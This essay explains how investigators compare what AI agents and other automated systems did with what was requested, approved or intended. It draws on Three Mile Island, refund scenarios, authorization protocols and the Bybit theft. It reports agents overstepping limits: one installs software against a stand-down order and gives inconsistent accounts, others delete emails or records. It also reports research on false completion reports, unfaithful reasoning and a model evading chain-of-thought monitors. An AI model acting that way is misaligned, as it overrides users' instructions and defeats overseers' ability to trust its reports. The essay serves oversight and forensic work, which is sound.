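# What an automated system actually did, compared with what was requested, approved or intended

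## Why a command is not proof of its result

Automated systems, such as autopilots, trading programs, radiotherapy machines and AI models that act through software, carry out operations without a person performing each one. When such a system causes damage or produces an unexpected result, investigators have to establish what it did and compare that with what someone requested, approved or intended. They were rarely watching at the time, so they work from records such as logs, account entries, instrument readings and video. The person or machine that made each record could not have captured everything.

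It is easy to mistake a record that a command was sent for evidence that the command worked. Engineers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. The best-known case involved a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the main pumps feeding water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure began to rise in the primary system, the circuit of water that cools the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open. Control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed while cooling water poured out of it as steam, according to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's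 *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*.

*The Need for Change*, the October 1979 report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, traced the false indication that the valve had closed to a single light. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not it actually closed. This usually made no difference, because the valve closed when the signal came.

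The operators inferred that the valve had closed and that the primary system was therefore not losing water through it. They then misinterpreted a second reading, which accurately showed a high water level in the pressurizer. The designers had seen no need for an instrument to show whether water covered the core, because the vessel around it was always full in normal operation. The operators assumed that enough water in the pressurizer meant enough water over the fuel, but this was no longer true with the valve open.

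The operators then acted on those two beliefs. They turned off the coolant pumps, which had started to vibrate as the pressure dropped. They also cut back the flow of emergency cooling water to keep it from filling the pressurizer completely. This would have been sensible if the plant had too much water, but it was running short. The water level in the vessel dropped, the core overheated and part of it melted.

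The valve stayed open for about 2 hours and 20 minutes. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve on the same line, and the leak stopped. The President's Commission described other readings from which they could have learned sooner that the valve was open. Steam from the relief valve left through a drain pipe with a temperature gauge, and under one of the plant's emergency procedures, 200°F in that pipe was a sign of an open valve. The recorded temperature reached 285°F. But the pipe had run hot for some time before the accident because the relief valve or one of its neighbours leaked slightly, and the operators attributed the heat to that leak. The steam ended up in a drain tank whose gauges also showed that something was wrong, but they were behind the main control panel, out of the operators' sight.

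It seems a little unfair to blame the operators for missing the evidence. The hot pipe had an innocent explanation that had been correct for weeks, they had to walk to the tank gauges to read them, and alarms were ringing throughout. The light was in front of them and appeared to show whether the valve had closed. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary* (2023) lists inadequate instrumentation among the root causes, naming both the drain tank's level indicator and the lack of a true position indicator for the valve. According to the summary, a "command to close" signal "is not an adequate proxy" for the valve's actual position.

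### How much a command signal is worth as evidence

A little probability makes the point exact. Suppose the control system has sent the signal to close, and consider two possibilities: the valve closed, or the valve stuck. The light looks the same either way. So

P(light indicates "closed" | valve closed) = P(light indicates "closed" | valve stuck) = 1

and the ratio of the two, which measures how far a reading should shift anyone's belief, is also 1. Say that valves of this type stick once in every hundred closings (an invented figure). The chance of a stuck valve is then 1% before the operator looks at the light and 1% afterwards. The light does settle a different question, whether the control system sent the signal at all. A technician tracing an electrical fault would find that useful. The operators needed to know about the valve.

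After the accident, the NRC called on every plant with an operating licence, and every applicant for one, in its action plan to provide control-room indication of relief and safety valve positions. NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements* lists this as item II.D.3. Another NRC document explains that plants generally had only indirect indication of these positions, which can mislead, and that a "positive indication" helps an operator diagnose a failure in time to limit the damage. A positive indication comes from the valve rather than from the signal sent to it.

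One way to tell whether a valve was actually open was to listen to it. The Electric Power Research Institute described the method in a February 1980 report. Engineers attach acoustic sensors, which work much like microphones, to the outside of a valve or to the pipe beside it. Steam rushing through an open valve is much louder than the background noise around a shut one. To find out whether the difference was large enough to rely on, engineers fitted sensors to six common types of relief and safety valve and operated the valves under simulated plant conditions. They also measured the background noise in two working plants, one for each main type of American reactor. *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position* reports that sound levels were 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it shut, depending on the type of valve.

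An open valve and a shut one now produce very different readings, so the reading can greatly change an operator's belief about whether the valve is open. The sensor detects escaping steam rather than the valve's position, and escaping steam is what mattered to the people in the control room. They would have wanted to know about steam leaving through a half-open valve, whatever command it had last received.

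But a sensor can also be wrong. A dead microphone, for example, produces the same silence as a shut valve. The NRC document therefore calls for a reliable indication and treats it as a supplement to other readings that a stuck valve would also affect, such as pressure in the primary system. NRC guidance from 1986 also refers to a requirement that staff observe valves with remote indicators at least every two years, to confirm that the indicator matches the valve's actual position.

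According to the same guidance, NRC staff had asked for a search of the incident reports that plants file, looking for cases in which an indicator showed a valve as open when it was closed, or the reverse. The staff judged such cases too infrequent to justify a rule that would rely only on indication at the valve itself. Plants can only report false indications that someone noticed, so the true number may be higher. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because most indicators are right most of the time and nobody could run a plant by walking to every valve. Despite the accident, records of commands are worth keeping and usually worth believing. But investigations normally concern unusual cases, which is when these records are more likely to be wrong.

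### The same gap in software

An actuator, such as a motor or the mechanism that moves a valve, turns a signal into a physical change. A sensor measures a quantity and produces a reading. Machine state means the contents and settings of a system at a given moment, such as valve positions in a power station or files and database rows in a computer. At Three Mile Island, the light showed the signal sent to the actuator, and no sensor showed the operators the valve's actual position.

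A language model on its own only produces text, so it cannot send an email or move money. An agent consists of an AI model that acts through tools and the software that runs the model. The harness is the part of that software that passes messages between the model and its tools. A tool call is the model's structured request for the harness to run an operation with given arguments, such as a refund with an order number and an amount.

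The harness typically gives the model an instruction and a list of available operations with their arguments. The model produces text in an agreed format that names an operation and fills in its arguments. The harness reads that text, may check it against some rules or ask a person to approve it, and then runs the operation, often by sending a message to another company's server. When a reply comes back, the harness passes it to the model as more text, and the model continues.

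So the model has no direct access to the customer's account. Its next output depends on the text the harness returned, much as the operators depended on what the control panel displayed. If the harness returns "refund issued" when the refund has failed, the model can't detect the mistake unless it checks with another tool.

The harness usually writes the log as well. A log, or execution log, is a time-ordered record of operations, written by the system that ran them or by a component around it. A programmer can have the harness write "refund issued" when it sends the message, before any reply has arrived. Like the valve light, that entry would look the same whether or not the refund went through. If the harness waits for the reply and records its contents, the entry is better evidence, because the reply comes from the service that was supposed to issue the refund. Two logs can therefore contain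 the same words but deserve quite different degrees of trust, and only someone who knows how the harness writes its entries can tell which log is more reliable.

### One refund, from instruction to balance

Consider an online shop that uses an agent for customer service. A customer has complained about a delivery, and an employee gives the agent a short instruction. From there the refund passes through seven stages:

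1. Request: the employee types "refund the late order".
2. Plan: the model works out that it should look up the order and issue a refund.
3. Proposed call: the model produces a tool call for a refund of $40.
4. Approval: the harness displays the proposed call, and a supervisor clicks "approve".
5. Execution: the harness sends the call to the payment service, which carries out the refund.
6. Reply: the payment service returns a message that the refund succeeded, and the harness passes it to the model.
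7. Effect: the customer's balance rises by $40.

What people request, what they approve and what the software executes can all differ. In this version they agree, but no single stage contains all the information. The employee's instruction does not mention $40, which first appears in the proposed call. The supervisor sees the $40, but the click alone does not establish that the supervisor checked which order was late. The payment service receives an amount and an order number, and may never receive the employee's instruction.

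In the valve example, the light on the panel corresponds to a log entry for the sent call, the steam to the customer's balance, and the microphone to a later query of the account. As evidence, the reply falls between the log entry and the query. Unlike the log entry, it comes from the party that ran the operation, but it is still only that party's report on its own work. The query may also go back to the same party, which would make it a later reading but not an independent one.

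Software is harder to investigate than the stuck valve in one respect. The valve heated a pipe and filled a tank whether or not anyone had planned to measure it, and investigators could go back to those traces. A refund has no such physical effects, so if no program wrote an entry when the money moved, and a later transaction has since changed the balance, there may be no trace left to find. Software also has an advantage, because a single payment can leave entries with the shop, the payment service and the customer's bank, which each keep records for their own reasons.

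Someone who looks into this refund a month later might find the employee's message, the model's plan, the supervisor's click, the harness's log, the payment service's entry and the current balance, or only two or three of them. They would need to work out which stage each record shows, who or what produced it, and what it could have left out or got wrong.

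## What was requested and what was intended

The $40 refund was easy to judge because the customer had only one late order. Suppose the customer had two, a lamp for $40 and a desk for $65. The employee has just read a complaint about the lamp and types the same instruction, "refund the late order". The model finds both orders in the account and proposes a refund for the desk, which is further behind schedule. The supervisor sees a proposed $65 refund for a customer with a late order, assumes the employee wanted this, and clicks "approve". The payment service refunds the desk.

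The employee did not get what they wanted, even though nobody lied and every record is accurate. To describe what went wrong, an investigator has to distinguish what the employee asked for from what each party meant.

The requested action is what a person or another system asked for, as the instruction expresses it. Here it is a refund for one late order. The words fit the lamp and the desk equally well, and "the" suggests the employee thought only one order was late. An intended action is what a particular party meant to bring about, so any description of it has to name that party. The employee meant the lamp. The supervisor meant to allow whatever the employee had asked for, and believed this was the desk. The agent's plan was to refund the desk. "Plan" here means only the steps listed in the model's output before the harness carries them out, so an investigator can read a plan without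 deciding whether a model has intentions as a person does.

The refund followed the agent's plan and fitted one reading of the request, but it was not what the employee intended. An incident report that called the refund "unintended" would leave unclear who had not intended it.

Instructions to agents are often much looser than this one. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to find and fix the bug in a program's login code. A programmer would understand the goal, but the instruction doesn't specify which files the agent should read, change or run. The paper's monitoring tool captures the text that passes between an agent and its model, and matches it with the operations the computer performs. The paper calls this text the "intent stream", but it contains only expressions of intent, so if the employee types "the late order" while thinking of the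 lamp, the lamp won't appear in it.

### An ambiguous word in a university lab

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case at a university lab that used six AI agents for its daily work. The lead researcher asked two of them about a software tool. One recommended installing it immediately, but an agent with an oversight role objected, and the researcher agreed to wait. The oversight agent then told the first agent to stand down, and the first agent acknowledged the message.

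Six hours later the researcher forwarded a social media thread about the same tool and asked the first agent for the day's insights. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem. The researcher answered "continué", which this researcher used to mean "keep talking". The agent replied that it would install the tool "with your approval" and started installing it in the same turn. It installed 107 components, overwrote the registry of its existing skills and tried to run an administrator command before the researcher noticed and told it to stop.

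Cuadros and Maiga consider "continué" ambiguous in context, since it could be read as a mild endorsement. But the message to stand down was clear and still in effect. An investigator therefore does not need to settle what the word meant to conclude that the installation broke an explicit instruction.

The agent also gave two explanations for its error. When the researcher stopped it, the agent said it had misread "continue" as authorization. Its account in a later debrief fitted a different cause, that a general instruction to be resourceful had outweighed the specific order not to install. Both explanations could be partly right. Cuadros and Maiga built their timeline mainly from system logs, command history and messages, and treated the debrief as the agent's own report, made without special knowledge of the cause. This seems right, because a model explaining an earlier action is producing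 new text about it and may be guessing much as an outsider would.

### Anscombe's shopping list

In her book *Intention* (1957, section 32), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained why an instruction and a log entry differ as evidence even when they contain exactly the same words.

A man goes shopping with a list that he or his wife wrote, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list includes butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list would not correct it. If he buys margarine and the detective writes down "butter", the mistake is in the record, and the detective should change the word.

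Anscombe added the condition that the mismatch "and this alone" constitutes the mistake, which allows for other mistakes. For example, the wife may have written "butter" when she meant margarine, in which case a husband who follows the list perfectly still brings home the wrong thing.

Philosophers often call the contrast a difference in "direction of fit". In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Michael Thompson explains that the shopper corrects a mismatch by changing the contents of the basket, and the detective by changing the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* objects to a common use of the label that treats the passage as a theory of beliefs and desires. It argues that Anscombe was contrasting two ways of knowing what happens, by recording it and by doing it. On either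 reading, an investigator has to find out what a text was for before deciding what a mismatch proves.

The employee's instruction is like the wife's list, and the agent's plan is like a list the shopper wrote for himself. The log should be like the detective's record. Suppose the employee typed "refund the lamp" and the payment service refunded the desk. The mistake would be in what the agent did, and editing the instruction afterwards would falsify evidence. If the log listed the lamp as refunded, the log would need correcting.

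Investigators often have the instruction and the log but can't check directly what the system did. Suppose the instruction specifies a refund for a lamp and the log shows a refund for a desk. The agent may have refunded the desk and the log is accurate, or it may have refunded the lamp and the log is wrong. Agreement between the instruction and the log doesn't establish what happened either. If the harness writes a log entry before the payment service replies, the entry only repeats the request. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw, because it showed that the valve had been signalled to close, whether or not it had closed.

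### Why a verdict should rest on a stated policy

It might seem natural to judge an agent by whether it did what someone intended. There is a good argument for judging it by a written rule instead:

1. People who work from records can't observe what someone meant. They have expressions of intention, such as messages, plans and clicks, and actions from which they can infer one.
2. An expression can be incomplete, as "refund the late order" is.
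3. An expression can be false. People misremember or lie about what they meant, and a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its output.
4. The same records can therefore fit several intentions, and careful investigators may disagree about which one someone had.
5. A verdict on compliance should not depend on which investigator read the records.
6. The verdict should therefore rest on a stated policy, written before the event, which specifies the permitted actions and what to do when an instruction is ambiguous.

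If the shop's policy was to ask before refunding when more than one order fits the request, the desk refund broke it, whichever order the employee had in mind. If the policy was to refund the order furthest behind schedule, the same refund complied. An investigator who had only the instruction, the delivery dates and the refund could not tell whether it broke the policy.

One could object that the argument makes intentions sound more hidden than they are. In section 4, Anscombe asked whether anyone can state another person's intentions with fair certainty, and pointed out that a description of what someone is doing often states what they intend. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* says that an ordinary description of what a person is doing is usually a list of intentional actions. Most refunds are like this too, and it is clear that the employee wanted to refund a late order. But the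 dispute is over the lamp and the desk, and nothing the employee did distinguishes between them. The argument holds as long as such cases exist, and they are the ones that reach an investigator.

A more serious difficulty is that a policy's wording can also be ambiguous. But people can test a policy on sample cases beforehand, when nobody yet has a stake in the answer. If the wording still leaves a case open, the verdict should be "undecidable", because an investigator who guesses what the policy's drafters had in mind is again inferring what people meant, just for different people.

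Some researchers already evaluate agents in this way. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) identifies false completion reports by comparing an agent's final response with the transcript of its run, a criterion that "requires no inference about intent". *From Evidence to Action* (2026) introduces a test suite of 656 cases. A program replays each run and checks whether the agent made the required enquiries, chose the right tools, targets and arguments, and produced the right changes. It does not read any hidden reasoning, and agents can take different routes and still pass. In some tests, agents retrieved relevant information but acted without decisive support for the action. The program can establish this without determining whether the agent misunderstood or disregarded the information.

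### Blame, repair and motive

One objection is that motive matters. English criminal law normally requires a guilty mind as well as a guilty act, and it treats someone who meant to cause harm differently from someone who foresaw the risk and went ahead. Motive also seems to matter for preventing a repeat. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) considers a coding agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete. The agent may have been pursuing a goal that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the instruction. A clearer instruction might fix a misunderstanding but would do little about a conflicting goal.

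Misdiagnosing a failure can also lead operators to make the wrong repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites a study in which false information planted in agents' shared memory looked like a fault in the model. Operators who believe the model is at fault may retrain it when they need to isolate the memory.

The objection is correct about blame and repair, but it doesn't show that investigators need to know an agent's motive to judge whether it complied. They can first establish that the agent deleted files outside its permission, and then ask why. Anscombe made a similar point in a debate over contraception, using the example of forging a cheque for a good cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the worthy purpose does not vindicate the forgery. A judge may consider the purpose when sentencing, but the cheque is still forged. Establishing what the agent did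 before asking why also guards against bias, since someone who has already decided that an agent "meant well" may read an unclear log generously.

To repair a system, operators largely need to know what caused an action rather than the motive behind it. They need to know which message, memory entry or tool result the model received before it acted, and records can contain all of these. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, describes how an investigator traces an action back through a session to a user's message, a stored memory, a scheduled trigger or the model's own earlier reasoning. The study classes this tracing as interpretation. A model can respond differently to the same inputs, so even a complete set of inputs may not point to a single explanation.

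Some rules mention intention, such as a ban on "knowingly" sending customer data to outsiders. An investigator applying one has to infer a state of mind, or whatever corresponds to it in a model, and should report that inference separately from the finding about what happened. Investigators from the research organizations METR and Redwood Research also inferred motives for the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and those inferences should be reported separately too. *Scheming in the wild* treats an incident as an ordinary error when the evidence is uncertain, but warns that this cautious default will become less plausible for some behaviour as models get better at understanding instructions.

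### A model's written reasoning as evidence of its plan

Many models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. The model writes this text and someone else may edit it, so readers can't assume it shows the agent's plan directly, even when it includes a sentence like "the desk is later, so I will refund the desk". *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the raw reasoning from the summary that a provider may release instead and from the explanation that a user sees. A summary can omit hesitations and reversals, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

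Even the raw reasoning text has to be judged in two separate ways. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect the behaviour they are looking for. Work from 2025 gave reasons for caution about faithfulness. Researchers put misleading hints into questions and checked whether models mentioned the hints' influence. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the results varied widely with the model and the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a more encouraging comparison, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without such training, but the comparison tested only hints that appealed to a user's opinion. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that explanations have some predictive power, but that it is still hard to predict when they will be unfaithful.

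In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play Texas Hold'em and state each decision on a labelled line before submitting it. The submitted action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model. When a simple program searched the free text for phrases like "should raise" instead, the apparent mismatch rate was 22% to 26% for the two models on which it could be measured. Most of this was measurement error, because the models had mentioned several options in passing and the program often picked the wrong one. An investigator who searches a long chain of thought for a suspicious phrase can easily make the same mistake.

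However, the decisions often didn't follow from the reasoning above them. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the chance it needed to break even at 0.167. It restated a rule to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than 0.05. The rule therefore required a raise, but the model decided to call because its hand seemed marginal. Misapplied rules made up about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret for that model, and 99.5% of them were in the cautious direction. Although a stated decision was good evidence of the model's next action, the stated reasons were weaker evidence of why the model chose it.

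Those low mismatch rates may not hold for longer tasks, since in the poker game the action came immediately after the decision, in the same response. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) analysed 108 steps in which the written reasoning of agents operating phone apps disagreed with the executed step. In 66 of them the agent performed a different type of action from the one it had described, and in 40 it acted on a different target. These counts don't give the overall rate of disagreement, but they show that a written plan can't replace a record of execution. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes checking the two against each other automatically. If an agent reports that it is ruling out a network fault, a separate record of its tool calls can confirm whether it ran a network test. An expert still has to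 judge whether that was a sensible thing to test.

Even when a model's reasoning is connected to its output, a monitor may not be able to use that reasoning. Li and colleagues had models analyse code for security flaws, and found that altering an internal signal associated with one reasoning step could change the final verdict. They then gave a jury of three AI models the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. For one of the models studied, the jury's labels exactly matched the human labels in 42% of cases; labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched in 53%. In a separate study of misleading hints, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but so did a rule that used only the final answer.

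OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Under adversarial conditions, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol overall to violate safety and security restrictions. A company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product, so the admission deserves some weight.

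Lower monitorability mainly makes clean reasoning weaker evidence of a harmless plan. In an invented example, 200 of 10,000 runs involve a plan to exceed the instructions, and incriminating text appears only in those 200. If the reasoning reveals 90% of such plans, 20 remain among the 9,820 runs with clean reasoning, or about 0.2%. If it reveals only half, 100 remain among 9,900, or about 1%, so an investigator who finds nothing suspicious has learned much less. In both cases, an explicit statement of a forbidden plan would still be strong evidence, unless the model was only describing an option it then rejected.

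OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Auditors may also have less of it to read in later models. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. They mainly feared that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning steps at all.

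## What was approved

A model's written reasoning may reveal its plan, but that doesn't mean the model had permission to carry it out. When the shop's agent refunded the desk instead of the lamp, the supervisor saw a proposed refund of $65 and clicked "approve". Whether that click authorized the refund depends on what the supervisor had the power to approve, what the screen described, and when the payment service acted.

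An approval covers an executed action only if the approver had the authority to approve it, the action matches the description they approved, and it was carried out while the approval was valid. The desk refund would fall outside its approval if the shop let supervisors approve refunds only up to $50, if the screen had shown a refund of $40, or if the approval expired after an hour and the payment service ran the refund a week later.

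The same definition applies to the university lab case, in which an agent installed a tool after the lead researcher typed "continué". The researcher had the authority to approve an installation, but the message didn't describe one. The agent itself described the installation and began it before the researcher could object.

Even when we know who clicked to approve an action, that person may not have had the authority to approve it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, distinguish authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorization, which determines what that identity may do. They propose "authenticated delegation", which lets an outside party such as a shop or bank verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission to take specific actions.

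### Authorized scope

People often permit a range of actions in advance. The authorized scope is the set of actions permitted to an actor, with limits on operation, target, arguments, amount and time. The shop might define its agent's scope like this:

| Limit | What the agent may do | An action outside the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Issue refunds | Change a customer's password |
| Target | Orders that arrived late | An order that arrived on time |
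| Arguments | Pay the card used for the purchase | Pay a different card |
| Amount | Up to $100 per refund | A refund of $140 |
| Time | During March | A refund on 2 April |

An action has to satisfy every row. Approval of one exact refund is then a scope containing only that refund, so individual and batch approvals can be compared in the same terms.

Whether a spending limit holds depends partly on where it is set. Suppose someone wants an agent to book a flight. If the person types the card details and a budget into the prompt, the budget holds only as long as the model follows the instruction and nobody tricks it. South and colleagues, who give this example, recommend authorizing the agent to buy from specific booking services, which store the card securely and can enforce a spending limit.

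*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a case in which a limit in the prompt failed. A researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. Her instruction still defined what the agent was authorized to do, so the deletions were unauthorized. But the email service had no way to detect the limit and carried them out.

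Someone still has to turn an ordinary instruction into a precise scope. South and colleagues outline a method for translating permissions written in everyday language into auditable access rules. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this research, notes that a model may choose the scope. Cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more permission than it received, but it can't show that the model translated the instruction correctly.

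### How a confirmation differs from a grant

The supervisor's click was a confirmation, which is a click or message of assent that is given in an interface and logged. The harness displayed the button and wrote the log entry, so the only record of the approval came from the system under investigation. A grant, by contrast, is a permission that an authorization server issues and records, so others can check it independently of the agent.

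Many websites already use grants, through a standard called OAuth 2.0, when an app asks to read someone's calendar. The app sends the person to an authorization server, usually in a web browser. The person signs in and approves the access there, so the app never needs their password. The server gives the app a code, which the app exchanges for an access token after proving its own identity. The app then presents the token to the calendar service, which checks it before releasing any data.

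*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to agents. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. An IETF working group adopted it and in September 2026 replaced it with the group's own draft, *AI Identity Management System* (AIMS). Both are works in progress and create no legal duty.

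The July text requires an agent to tie a user's click to a grant from the authorization server, and recommends turning the click into an authorization event before the agent accesses a protected resource. Clicks in the agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and an agent must not treat them as sufficient. The authorization server can instead send a notification to the user's phone, where the user approves or denies the operation outside the agent's interface. Kasselman and colleagues admit that mid-task confirmations may need more design work, because their recommended protocol doesn't suit such confirmations well.

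An agent can obtain a token on its own behalf by proving its identity to the server, with no user involved, so a grant doesn't always mean that a person approved anything. An investigator who finds a grant in the server's log therefore has to check whether a user was involved. Other proposals put more emphasis on evidence of a person's consent. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) proposes a verifiable way for a person to delegate individual operations to an agent. Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization* (IETF, 2026), makes records of user confirmation a separate component.

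### Binding an approval to exact arguments

Even a genuine grant may be too broad to settle a dispute. If the server recorded only that the supervisor approved "a refund", the grant would fit the lamp and the desk equally well. The approval has to cover the arguments that determine the effect, and this takes five steps:

1. Fix the arguments. The harness writes out the complete call, with the order number, the amount of $65 and the card to pay, and leaves nothing for the model to fill in later.
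2. Show them. The authorization server displays those arguments to the supervisor.
3. Hash them. The server computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
4. Issue the grant. Once the supervisor has signed in and approved, the server signs and records a grant containing the hash, the approver's identity and an expiry time.
5. Check at execution. The payment service computes the hash of the call it has received and compares it with the one in the grant. It also checks the signature and expiry time, and refuses the call if anything fails.

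If the agent changed the amount to $85 after the approval, the hashes would differ and the payment service would refuse the request. The server and the payment service must write the arguments in the same format, because "$65" and "$65.00" have different hashes. The grant should also work only once, or the agent could refund the desk twice with identical arguments.

Fixing the arguments can be hard because some of them only point to something else. If the approved call attaches "contract.pdf", someone can replace the file's contents without changing its name. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented policy for a firm's outgoing email that avoids this by requiring a grant that names the recipient and includes a hash of the attachment's contents. The mail gateway then hashes the file it delivers. An auditor can compare the two hashes afterwards, but Zhao recommends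 that the gateway check the grant before delivery, which could prevent a wrong email as well as detect it.

Kasselman and colleagues describe a related tool called a transaction token. A service can exchange a broad access token for a short-lived one that is tied to a particular transaction and contains details such as the amount. A thief who found this token in a log file could not use it for a larger payment. The token protects these details as they pass between services, but it is evidence of approval only if someone approved them earlier.

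### Why a claim of approval needs an independent record

Suppose the shop claims that a supervisor approved every refund, including its amount. Zhao's authorization condition requires evidence of both the approval and the arguments it must cover under the policy. If only the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) records the approvals, or if the independent records omit a required value, no sound rule can classify the claim as supported.

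Here a sound rule is one that returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Otherwise it returns "undecidable". Zhao assumes that independent writers record accurately what passes through them and that the audited party can't alter their records. The proof compares two possible histories, which Zhao calls worlds:

- In world 1, a supervisor approved every refund and the harness logged each click.
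- In world 2, nobody approved the desk refund, but the harness logged a click anyway.

The payment service's records are the same in both worlds because it records payments, not clicks. A rule that reads only records has to return the same verdict for any two worlds if all their records match. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

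The proof also works if an authorization server recorded the approval but left out the amount, because the entry would be the same whether the supervisor approved $65 or $40. This is a practical problem for AIMS because, according to Zhao, the minimum audit fields in the September draft include the requested action but not arguments such as its recipient. A company could therefore log all the minimum fields and still be unable to prove that a person approved what the agent did.

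This result concerns certainty, so a confirmation log can still be useful evidence. An investigator who knows that a harness writes an entry only after a real click might reasonably believe the entry, but would be relying on the software under examination. The proof also assumes that an approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's owner, which would be false if someone else used the supervisor's computer to approve the action. Zhao presents the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and pairs it with conditions on missing actions and incomplete logs.

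Such a claim can be much easier to disprove. If the server's log is complete for the relevant period, one email that the agent sent without permission is enough to disprove the claim that a person gave permission for every email.

### What the signers approved in the Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit was moving ether from a cold wallet, kept offline for security, to a warm wallet used for daily operations. The cold wallet required signatures from several people. Thieves took control of the cold wallet during the transfer and stole about $1.5 billion in virtual assets, according to the FBI, which attributed the theft to North Korea.

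According to Bybit's announcement that day, the signing interface displayed the correct destination address, so the signers believed they were approving an ordinary transfer to the exchange's own warm wallet. They actually authorized a change of control over the cold wallet, because the transaction altered the logic of its smart contract, the blockchain program that determined who could move the money.

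The signatures were genuine and bound to the exact data that the blockchain executed. A hash check at execution would have passed, because the data had not changed since signing. The failure came at the second step, when the interface showed the signers something other than what they were about to sign.

Whether the signers approved the transaction depends on what counts as approval. If approval means agreeing to a described action, they approved the transfer described to them. If the policy requires only a set number of valid signatures, the transaction complied. Both definitions matter, because a blockchain can enforce only the second, while the exchange presumably cared about the first.

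The blockchain is a reliable independent record of what the signers signed, but it doesn't record what they saw on their screens. Evidence of that had to come from elsewhere, such as the signers' recollections and their computers. A safer procedure would decode the transaction on a separate device and display its operation and target in readable form. Showing only a hash would not help unless the signers could independently work out what it should be.

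### Approvals that do not add up

In the Bybit case, one approval covered the wrong action, but a series of approvals can also go wrong even when each one covers the right action. Suppose a supervisor approves 47 refunds of $40 over a month, each for a plausible complaint, and all of them go to the same customer. The supervisor approved every payment but never considered whether to pay one customer a total of $1,880.

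Huang argues that this gap is a general weakness in agent oversight. Users describe a whole task, the software requests permission for one operation at a time, and harm appears in the overall outcome. An approval record could list 47 approved operations without showing their combined result.

Huang's main example fits the argument less well. An investor using a coding agent from the company Replit had written key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records. Huang attributes this outcome to a long series of unchallenged operations. But deleting the records was objectionable on its own, and a rule requiring separate approval for deletions might have prevented it.

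The refunds need a limit on the whole sequence. The shop can cap each refund at $100 and each customer's total at $200 a month. The sixth $40 refund would then need a new approval, because it would bring the total to $240. Some harmful combinations of actions don't involve a total. For example, an agent may have permission to read the customer list and send email, even though the shop never intended it to email the list to anyone. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history, scope and budget so that it can reject prohibited combinations.

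Software can prohibit the combination only if someone has thought of it first. Alternatively, the agent can ask the user to approve the intended result before it starts, as some programming tools already do. This works well when people can specify and check the result, for example that a database must still contain all its records. It is harder with an instruction like "improve customer relations", which Huang would regard as granting a licence rather than defining a task.

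If the shop's policy had no monthly limit, all 47 refunds complied with it, and nobody approved the total. An investigator should treat these as separate findings. Calling the last refund a violation would mean inventing a limit after the event.

### Approvers who do not understand

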